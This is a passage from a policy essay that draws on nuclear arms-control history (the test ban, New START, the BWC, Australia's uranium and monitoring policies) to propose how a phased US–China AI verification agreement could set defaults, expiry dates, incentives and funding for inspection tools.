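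What happens if nobody acts by a deadline matters a great deal. In 1992 the US Congress stopped American nuclear tests for nine months, allowed at most 15 more before the end of September 1996, and barred them after that unless another country tested. If later politicians did nothing, testing would end. In the 1970s, President Carter had proposed a complete ban with the opposite default. It would last five years, which he later cut to three, and then end unless the Senate voted to renew it. Journalists speculated that he had chosen three years to leave the next president free to test. Almost nobody liked the proposal, and the talks failed.

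New START shows the risk of setting an expiry date for a whole agreement. When it expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia had no successor treaty to replace it. The reference agreement should therefore set expiry dates only for the provisions that weaken verification. The exchange of lists could continue indefinitely, while each side's right to refuse network taps would end on a fixed date unless both agreed to extend it.

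There is less evidence that tying benefits to upgrades works. Australia sells uranium to states without nuclear weapons only if they have accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol. This gives buyers a reason to accept stronger inspections, but it is hard to tell how many would have accepted them anyway. For AI, the equivalent benefit would be access to better chips. The United States could license a newer generation for sale to China as each stage took effect, but the offer would lose value as Chinese chip factories improved, and China has no equally obvious reward to offer in return. The method would probably work better with third countries that want chips but can't make their own.

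The parties could also limit their promises to what they can check. Two of the historical cases loosely support this. Governments could detect atmospheric tests from far away, and the three original parties to the 1963 treaty stopped conducting them. The BWC banned all biological weapons but had no way to verify compliance, and the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale. Other differences between the cases may partly explain these outcomes. The rule also protects states better against betrayal than against getting stuck at an early stage, since the 1963 treaty followed it closely and never extended to underground tests. Under this rule, the two governments in the reference agreement shouldn't add a cap on training runs while they still rely on declarations.

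A group of states can sometimes get around a veto. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) recounts how a single country could block the comprehensive test ban in 1996 because the negotiations required consensus. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. But the treaty can't take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, so there is a moratorium that most countries respect but no binding ban. Two governments in a bilateral agreement have no such assembly, so they would need to establish the right to stronger checks in the original treaty.

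Some of the most encouraging evidence supports protecting the budget for better tools. In 1963 the sceptics made more monitoring a condition of their support. Australia now hosts 21 stations of the test ban's monitoring network, and the Lowy Institute argues that this early investment brought the country technical skill and political standing. It wants Australia to fund a research programme on AI verification and offer working data centres for trials. Governments could write such funding into the deal that ratifies the first stage, when opponents of the agreement have the most bargaining power and a good reason to ask for better checks. If each side in the reference agreement set aside 1% of the value of its chips, it would have about $300 million for the taps, sensors and red teams that the next stage needs.
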